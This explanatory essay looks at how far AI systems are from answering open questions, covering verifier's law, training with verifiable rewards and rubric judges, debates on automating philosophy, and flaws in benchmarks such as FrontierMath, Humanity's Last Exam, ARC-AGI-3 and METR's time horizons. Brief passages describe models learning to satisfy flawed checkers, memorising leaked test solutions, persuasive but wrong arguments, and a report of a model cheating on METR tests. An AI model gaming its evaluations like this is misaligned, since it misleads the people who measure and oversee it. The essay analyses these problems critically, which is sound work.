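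Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22% said such a system existed, while 52% said reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the poll predates the Riemann proof.

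Forecasters' short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term predictions to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 had predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Riemann proof was followed by an abrupt change in the forecast for another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The newsletter thezvi reports that the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in real-money markets within about a week. Its author thought 5% had been too low, but called the jump an overreaction. A tenfold change after one proof suggests that traders had little idea of the right number before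 it, and they may not have had a much better idea afterwards.

### Selected successes and new kinds of question

The trend argument relies on successes that companies chose to announce. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI saying that it had tried its model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Six were open at the time, and OpenAI announced a solution to one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote, so more than half went to other problems. We know about these other attempts only because OpenAI disclosed them. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, Tao complains that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed.

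Navier–Stokes was also the most likely problem to be solved. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed it would be next. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a selected example, because people had named it for decades as the problem whose solution would show that AI had become dangerously capable. Selection doesn't matter for the claim that AI can answer *some* famous open questions, since one success is enough to prove it, but estimating the odds for a particular question requires counting the failures too.

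Outsiders can check a Lean proof without trusting the company that released it, but they can't do the same for most claims about faster research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had one, by its own definition and measurements. The claim may well be true, but it's a weaker forecasting success than Hassabis's because OpenAI made the prediction, built the system and judged the result.

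Even a complete and independent record would not show how far the trend extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. That leaves out conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will. Better AI researchers might eventually build systems that can answer those too, but we can't predict when from the dates of past proofs, because nobody has yet settled such a question, with or without a machine.

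## The case that the distance depends on whether answers can be checked

Some researchers think the distance between AI systems and an open question depends on whether a program can check the answer. They expect the systems to advance quickly on questions that can be checked this way and slowly on all others. The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but settled no famous question in philosophy. Their explanation is that an automatic check lets developers train a model by trial and error, and lets the finished model search for an answer in the same way.

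### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei stated the view as a law in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which compares the work of solving a task with the work of checking a solution. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks take longer to check than to solve. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it's good for people would take years.

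Wei's law is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. His conditions for "easy to check" are roughly these:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Checks can run on many answers at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks how good the answer is.
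5. The check can rank answers, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

One task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, because a program can measure any proposed arrangement and compare it with the others. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this using what Wei calls a very clever form of guess-and-check. The Riemann hypothesis meets most of the conditions but not the last, since a proof either passes or fails. The question of whether humans have free will fails the first condition.

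Wei's main evidence is that most of the tests researchers have proposed for AI are easy to mark, and that AI has so far solved them. This supports the claim about checkable tasks but is much weaker evidence about uncheckable ones because, as Wei points out, a test that is hard to mark is unlikely to become popular. Progress on uncheckable tasks may therefore seem slow partly because nobody has measured some of it.

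The law is also little help in predicting when a question will be answered. Lean could check a proof that settles P versus NP, but somebody has to find one first.

Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, and Willison (2025) quotes its main passage. Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires that it can start again after a failure, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. For other tasks, he argues, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that need common sense and knowledge of the situation.

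The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks can move as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models spanning three years to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable. This is encouraging for long projects with a definite goal, but less so for the question of free will, where we wouldn't know what standard to grade even a very good attempt against.

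### How a check trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from a large set of questions with known answers. Suppose one of them asks for the remainder on dividing $7^{100}$ by 13, which is 9. Training on this question goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers, say eight, each with its own working. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
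2. A program compares each final number with 9. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The program converts the rewards into scores by comparing each answer with the rest of the group.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become a little more likely and those in low-scoring answers a little less likely.

The software then moves on to other questions and repeats the process many times. A common formula for the scores comes from a method called group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the score

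$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rare successes count for more, so a single right answer among eight would score +2.65. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

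This makes very hard questions nearly useless for training. If a model gets a question right once in 1,000 tries, more than 99% of its groups of eight tries will contain no right answer. The method works best on questions the model already answers correctly some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether training this way adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Every token in an answer gets the same score. Karpathy complained about this crudeness, calling it "sucking supervision through a straw", according to Understanding AI, but he also thinks the method works. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that models trained this way had developed their own strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations, that would have been very hard to teach with earlier methods.

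Developers can't train a model on the answer to an open question, because nobody knows it. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes two kinds of checking. In the first, a program checks answers to the question we want to solve, as when a programming task comes with its own tests. In the second, we check answers to related questions that somebody has already solved. Open mathematics allows both, since a model can practise on solved problems and then have Lean check its proof of an open one. To explain the collapse of the palace states around 1200 BC, a model could practise on better-understood events, but no program could check its final explanation. Conceptual questions allow neither, although a program may be able to check parts of an answer, such as whether its premises contradict each other.

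### Searching with a checker

After training, a system can make many attempts at a question and keep one that passes the check. The attempts don't need to be reliable if checking is easy, as Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. One of his examples is differential equations, where a dubious method can produce a solution that is easy to confirm. To solve $y' = -xy$, one can guess $y = e^{-x^2/2}$. The derivative of the guess is $-xe^{-x^2/2}$, which equals $-xy$, so the guess is a solution.

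Suppose a model makes 5,000 attempts at a question, and each has an independent probability $p = 0.001$ of being right. The chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.999^{5{,}000}$, or 99.3%. A perfect checker would find a right answer whenever there was one, so with one the model would succeed 99.3% of the time. Without a checker, someone who picked one of the answers at random would be right 0.1% of the time.

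Now suppose the checker passes every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. Among the 5,000 attempts we'd expect 5 right answers and about 50 wrong ones to pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. If $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers that pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With 50,000 attempts, the checker would accept about 50 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and we'd be no better at telling them apart. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers. On a harder question $p$ is smaller, so the checker has to be stricter.

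A second checker with the same 1% error rate would raise the share from 9% to about 91% if the two checkers' errors were independent. If both accept the same wrong answers, the second would not raise the share.

Lean's $f$ is very close to zero once people have agreed on the statement to be proved. Most other checks are worse. Software tests, for example, cover only what somebody thought to test. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same program.

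In training, too, if $p = 0.001$ and $f = 0.01$, ten out of every eleven rewarded answers are wrong. Training would then mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### Rewards without an answer key

Developers have tried to extend this kind of training to questions that no program can mark. One way is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have another model act as the judge. For the question of whether it's wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, a rubric might give:

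- 3 points for separating harm to the dead person from harm to trust among the living
- 2 points for answering the objection that nothing can harm the dead
- 1 point for not assuming the conclusion

An essay that did the first and last of these would earn 4 points out of 6, or a reward of 0.67. The rest of the training could stay the same.

Since 2025, researchers have reported gains from training models with rubrics on medical questions, where experts can often list what a good answer has to mention. This is real progress beyond mathematics and code, but similar rubrics often score the tests as well, so higher scores may partly show that the model has learned what rubrics reward. In medicine, the experts' lists can eventually be checked against whether patients recover, but ethics has no equivalent check.

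The group-relative formula can also magnify a judge's biases. Suppose the judge gives two essays 0.71 and the other six 0.70. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the two essays score +1.73 and the six score −0.58, the same as if two were right and six were wrong. If the 0.01 difference came only from the judge's bias toward long sentences, the model would learn to write long sentences. Without the division, training would still favor long sentences, but less strongly. A judge model could reason at length before scoring, but so far extra thinking hasn't made models better at judging philosophical arguments.

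Whoever writes the rubric also needs some idea of what good philosophy is. In AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis argues that the lack of a working definition is the main obstacle to automating philosophy. He proposes defining it as finding new ways to divide reality into areas that people can study separately. The essay won $6,000 in a competition, but the judges doubted his definition. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher Bradford Saad writes that it captures at best a fairly narrow aspect of philosophy, and the philosopher David Manley points out that theoretical physicists do the same kind of work. A model trained on this definition might excel at one part of philosophy without improving at the rest.

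### Whether philosophy is an exception

Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in AI and philosophy, thinks philosophy may be unusually hard to automate. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares the problem to drawing hands. In January 2024, image generators could produce convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. Good examples of hands made up a small part of the training data, as good examples of philosophy do. But anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, developers can photograph more hands, and people understand how hands work. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or say explicitly how to do it well, and it's hard to tell whether a model is improving at it.

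Dai later added that AI-generated hands had become much better. That fits his argument, since it suggests that a shortage of good data is a temporary problem when failures are easy to see.

One reader asked Dai why models wouldn't pick up philosophical skill from the existing literature and human ratings. The reader also expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai was uncertain about much of this, but worried that AI systems optimised for persuasion would produce bad philosophical arguments that people couldn't resist. This seems to be the more serious problem, because people may well notice clumsy philosophy, but training on human ratings rewards arguments that look good to the raters, including some that are wrong.

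Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science. In his view, its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences differ among themselves, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if he is right, AI systems able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small parts of a problem. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. A reply to the post points out that philosophy has nothing comparable to set theory, which gives mathematics a formal foundation, or to science's Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones.

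Training AI to do philosophy depends more on whether a program can check the answers than on whether philosophers work like scientists. Mathematicians also work mostly by thinking, but proof checkers have helped AI in mathematics. So AI could still be slow to learn the methods of philosophy even if Williamson is right about what they are.

Philosophy's record may also look worse than it is, because once someone finds a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, the question tends to become part of another field, as many questions about matter and the mind have. If AI systems found such methods, we might credit physics or psychology with the answers and still think philosophy was making no progress.

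### Knowledge without selection

A more optimistic argument comes from a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, and never for giving the right answers to philosophical questions.
2. People still know things that nobody can directly verify, such as that stars beyond the visible universe continue to exist. They also know some philosophy, for example that logical positivism (roughly, the view that a claim is meaningless unless logic or observation can settle it) is false.
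3. So a general ability to reason, selected for other purposes, can produce philosophical knowledge.
4. Developers will aim at philosophical competence more directly than evolution did, so AI systems should eventually have more of it than people.

The argument makes it hard to insist that knowledge always requires an automatic check, but it is weaker evidence that AI could settle the questions philosophers still argue about. Several of the philosophical examples are theories that most philosophers have rejected, and a person can know that a theory is wrong without knowing which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog claims a positive answer to a disputed probability puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, but invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example.

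The fourth step is also doubtful, because developers can only aim at what their judges reward. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started from the wrong assumptions would still end up wrong. They put the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but don't say when.

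### A ladder of judges

One of the essay's proposals is to train AI systems in stages. Human philosophers would grade the first systems on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next ones, and so on.

The plan relies on judges being able to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. People can often do this. For example, many can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote very good philosophy, though few could have written it. But recognising quality isn't always easier than producing it. Confirming that a chess move is the best available can take as much work as finding it, because both require considering the opponent's possible replies. Judging an argument likewise requires considering objections, including some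 that nobody has raised yet.

Judges can also miss flaws because they don't know where to look. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that most of the things in its author's house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, probably have unnoticed flaws that make his life worse. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see, and training would give a model just as little reason to fix flaws that its judges don't see.

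A flaw is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Many philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples that readers could follow in minutes. A judge might therefore catch many more flaws in an AI system's answer if another AI system searched for objections.

Errors could still build up from one stage to the next. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each stage that the new judges start rewarding something that only resembles good philosophy, and that no later judge can undo the mistake. The chance of keeping the original standards through ten stages would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they agree. That would help with independent mistakes, but systems that learned from the same books and human judges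 would probably share many mistakes.

Someone also has to choose the first judges. A commenter on Dai's essay expected every philosophical tradition to want a superhuman AI philosopher on its side. The commenter found that ChatGPT already leaned towards analytic philosophy, the style dominant in English-speaking universities, and that friends in the continental European tradition disliked this. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might never converge, because the ideal follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian.

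### Choosing methods on checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman, which avoids grading philosophy, may be more promising. Developers would train superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would score the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The systems with the best scores would then answer the questions that nobody can check.

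Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophers already borrow some of their habits, such as a preference for simple theories, from fields with clearer answers.

But a test made of checkable questions can't distinguish between two systems that differ only on uncheckable ones. Suppose two systems reason identically about physics and elections, but one assumes that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's and the other assumes it matters much less. They would get the same score, so the plan would give us no reason to prefer either one's ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answering moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but hopes that a superintelligent system would at least be free of common human biases.

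A high score can also be luck. If 100 systems each had a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, the best score on a test of 1,000 questions would average about 73.6%, even though none reasoned better than the others. Retesting the top scorers on new questions would reveal this.

Developers could test part of the plan without settling any philosophical questions. They could select the ways of reasoning that work best in mathematics and physics, then check whether those also work best in forecasting. If they didn't, there would be little reason to trust them on questions such as free will.

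Success in fields where answers can be checked might not carry over to ethics. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes that long-range forecasts are hard to check, but that people can grade short-range ones. Ethics never provides such results. He also thinks that some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer, in which case we would want an AI to extend our concepts in the way we would endorse. Success in physics is little evidence of whether it would do that. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if moral truths depend on our own attitudes, they should be easier to find, because we can verify what we would care about under other conditions. That seems doubtful, since nobody can observe what people would want after ideal reflection.

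### Clarifying instead of answering

Ladders and tests of reasoning both treat philosophy as a search for correct theories, but Ludwig Wittgenstein thought its proper task was to clear up confusions in our use of language. If he was right, AI may already be close to doing philosophy well, because language models are good at clarifying and criticising text. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep improving those skills. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* takes a similarly practical approach and recommends starting from what language models can reliably do now, which it describes as medium-complexity language tasks, repeated many thousands of times if necessary.

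Suppose two people disagree about whether a man under hypnosis acts freely. A model might identify that one of them uses "freely" to mean "nobody threatened him" and the other uses it to mean "he could have done otherwise". The disagreement might then disappear. The two people can roughly check the clarification by saying whether it matches what they meant, though they may accept a bad one because it flatters them.

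Other disagreements would remain. Carlsmith gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. Two people could agree on what "pain" and "wrong" mean, and on everything the experiments would do to the pigs, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. A model could help them see exactly where they differ, but they would still have to decide how much a pig's pain matters.

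## How the gap is measured with tests whose answers are known

Most tests of AI systems avoid disagreements of this kind by using questions whose answers somebody already knows. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that people can compare systems. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the best systems went from failing almost every question on the hardest benchmarks to answering most of them correctly. How much we can infer from this progress about open questions depends on what the benchmarks contain and how far we can trust the scores.

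### How three hard benchmarks work

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, set out to build the last broad academic exam that AI systems would need. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and selected the questions in stages:

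1. Contributors tried each question on several leading models of 2024. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right.
2. About 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded them and suggested improvements.
3. The organisers and reviewers approved the best ones for the exam.

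Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones in training. The exam excludes questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. A second model marks the exam by comparing each final answer with the answer key, ignoring the working.

The filter makes the launch scores hard to interpret. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a model could score up to about 5% by guessing at random. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, probably because the filter included it and contributors had discarded the questions it could answer. An equally able model that made different mistakes would have scored higher. Phan and colleagues warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

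Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. The humanities and social sciences, which include philosophy, make up about 9%, or roughly 225 questions. The rules exclude open-ended and subjective questions, so a contributor could ask which argument Kant gave for a claim, but not whether the argument succeeds.

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who joined the project for Tier 4, describes the task as inventing problems that a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The essay says each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, which nobody could guess and a program could mark instantly. Under the current procedure, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason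 and run Python code for up to a million tokens, then submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems now in FrontierMath and keeps the rest private, but OpenAI has access to some of the private ones. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts the controversy that followed when people learned of OpenAI's access. At the time, OpenAI had nearly all the problems and solutions, and Epoch AI had kept back only 50 problems for independent testing. The two organisations said a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems, but outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI kept to it.

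ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small visual games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for a competition. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the games to its developer's servers, whereas the competition programs run offline.

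The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a calculation that amounts to the following. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system completes it in $a$ actions, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right).$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system could therefore complete every level and still score 1% overall, so a score near zero doesn't show how many levels it finished. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed 100%. Only actions in the game count, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

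Scores on all three benchmarks rose quickly:

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 (launch) | o1 | 8.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions | Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | July 2025 (launch) | Best model | About 5% |
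| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected problems | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

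Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the February score on Humanity's Last Exam and a score of around 90% for human experts in their own fields. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the first and last Tier 4 scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The last score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. GPT-6 Astra later solved the only problem that no AI system had solved before.

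The rows for each benchmark don't form a consistent series, because the questions or the conditions changed between them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), for example, describes an agent system that answered 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems with no limit on tokens. The result is credible because Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. But it isn't directly comparable with a result from a system that had to stop after a million tokens.

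### Wrong answer keys

In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one was an error in the marking program, which had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. In May a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of 350 (42%).

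Of the 147 faulty problems, 19 were among Tier 4's 50. AI co-mathematician's 48% on Tier 4 in May came from 23 correct answers. If none of the 19 faulty problems could be answered correctly, there were at most 31 sound problems, and it solved at least 74% of them. The true figure may be lower, since some errors may not have affected the answer. Part of the jump from 48% in May to 97.6% in September probably came from fixing the test.

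Humanity's Last Exam had a similar weakness. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After a later audit of a sample, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) presents a revised exam, but the answers to some of its questions are still in dispute.

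These errors limit what a high score can mean. If 15% of the answers in a key are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score about 85%. A model that scores 95% must give some of the key's wrong answers. It might make the same mistakes as the contributors or have had access to the key.

### Broken tests and leaked solutions

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the benchmark as 2,294 problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic tests. Many AI developers reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked.

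In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in that subset. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (around 16% of the whole subset), had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

A leaked solution is especially useful when the test is broken. Suppose a model is told to make a program reject empty files, but the hidden test also requires the exact error message "no rows found". A model that works from the instructions will probably word the message differently and fail, while one that remembers the original programmer's fix will pass. Because problems like this favour memory over independent work, scores well above 84% could be a sign of contamination.

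Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but it also makes errors harder to find, because fewer people can check the answers. FrontierMath had been in use for more than a year before Epoch AI discovered how many of its problems were faulty.

### The effect of the harness

The two September scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it selects. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a score of 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own software. It also reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level as people did.

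OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes. The first kept the model's reasoning available from one move to the next. The second, compaction, condensed older material so that the model could continue a long session. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

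People would also do badly at a puzzle game if they forgot their reasoning after every move, so the low scores may have reflected poor memory more than poor learning. Poor perception may also have contributed, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone comparing two companies' models should give both the same harness. But if we want to know whether any AI system can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, we should use the best harness available, and in September the score with that harness was close to 100%. A developer might tune its harness to the general format of the games, which would make the score a poorer guide to other tasks.

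The ARC-AGI-3 competition also suggests that the software around the model matters a great deal. Entries had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness, although the games were different.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from a best score of 5% to saturation in about 14 months. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company ranks models, now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond instead. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists the main charts for OpenAI's November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of them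 used Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3.

Systems can still make mistakes on tests they have saturated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in related groups of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual prompts right, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of groups. Most of that drop comes from requiring four right answers, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right about 89% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so they are more relevant to tasks such as reading a microscope image than to mathematics.

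### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A new benchmark starts again near zero, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

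$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The formula shows why saturated benchmarks are uninformative. Suppose two models have abilities of 150 and 160, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.15. The models' expected scores are 98.9% and 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 155, their expected scores would be 32% and 68%.

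Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's comparison, ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model needs to gain about 13 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points on WeirdML. The same percentage-point gain on two benchmarks can therefore represent very different gains in ability.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit a table of models' scores well. Models tested on several benchmarks link the old benchmarks to the new ones. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't "twice as capable"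 as one at 80.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. For example, a system that is excellent at proving theorems could score lower than one that is fairly good at everything.

We also can't use the index to measure how far a model is from solving an open problem, because estimating a problem's difficulty requires some models to succeed at it. Suppose the problem's slope is 0.2 and every model so far has an ability below 165 and has failed. A difficulty of 200 would make those failures almost certain, but so would a difficulty of 300. The best model might be 35 points away or 135, and we can hardly tell which from the failures alone.

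### METR's time horizons

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often a model completes each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the task's length and $H$ is the model's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

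$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task's length doubles. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance of success is $1/(1+e^{1.2})$, or 23%. For an 80% chance, the task must be $\ln 4/0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 12 minutes long. For a 99% chance, the task must be one that takes a person about 18 seconds.

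eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a horizon isn't the length of time a model can keep running. A model might take five minutes or all night to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

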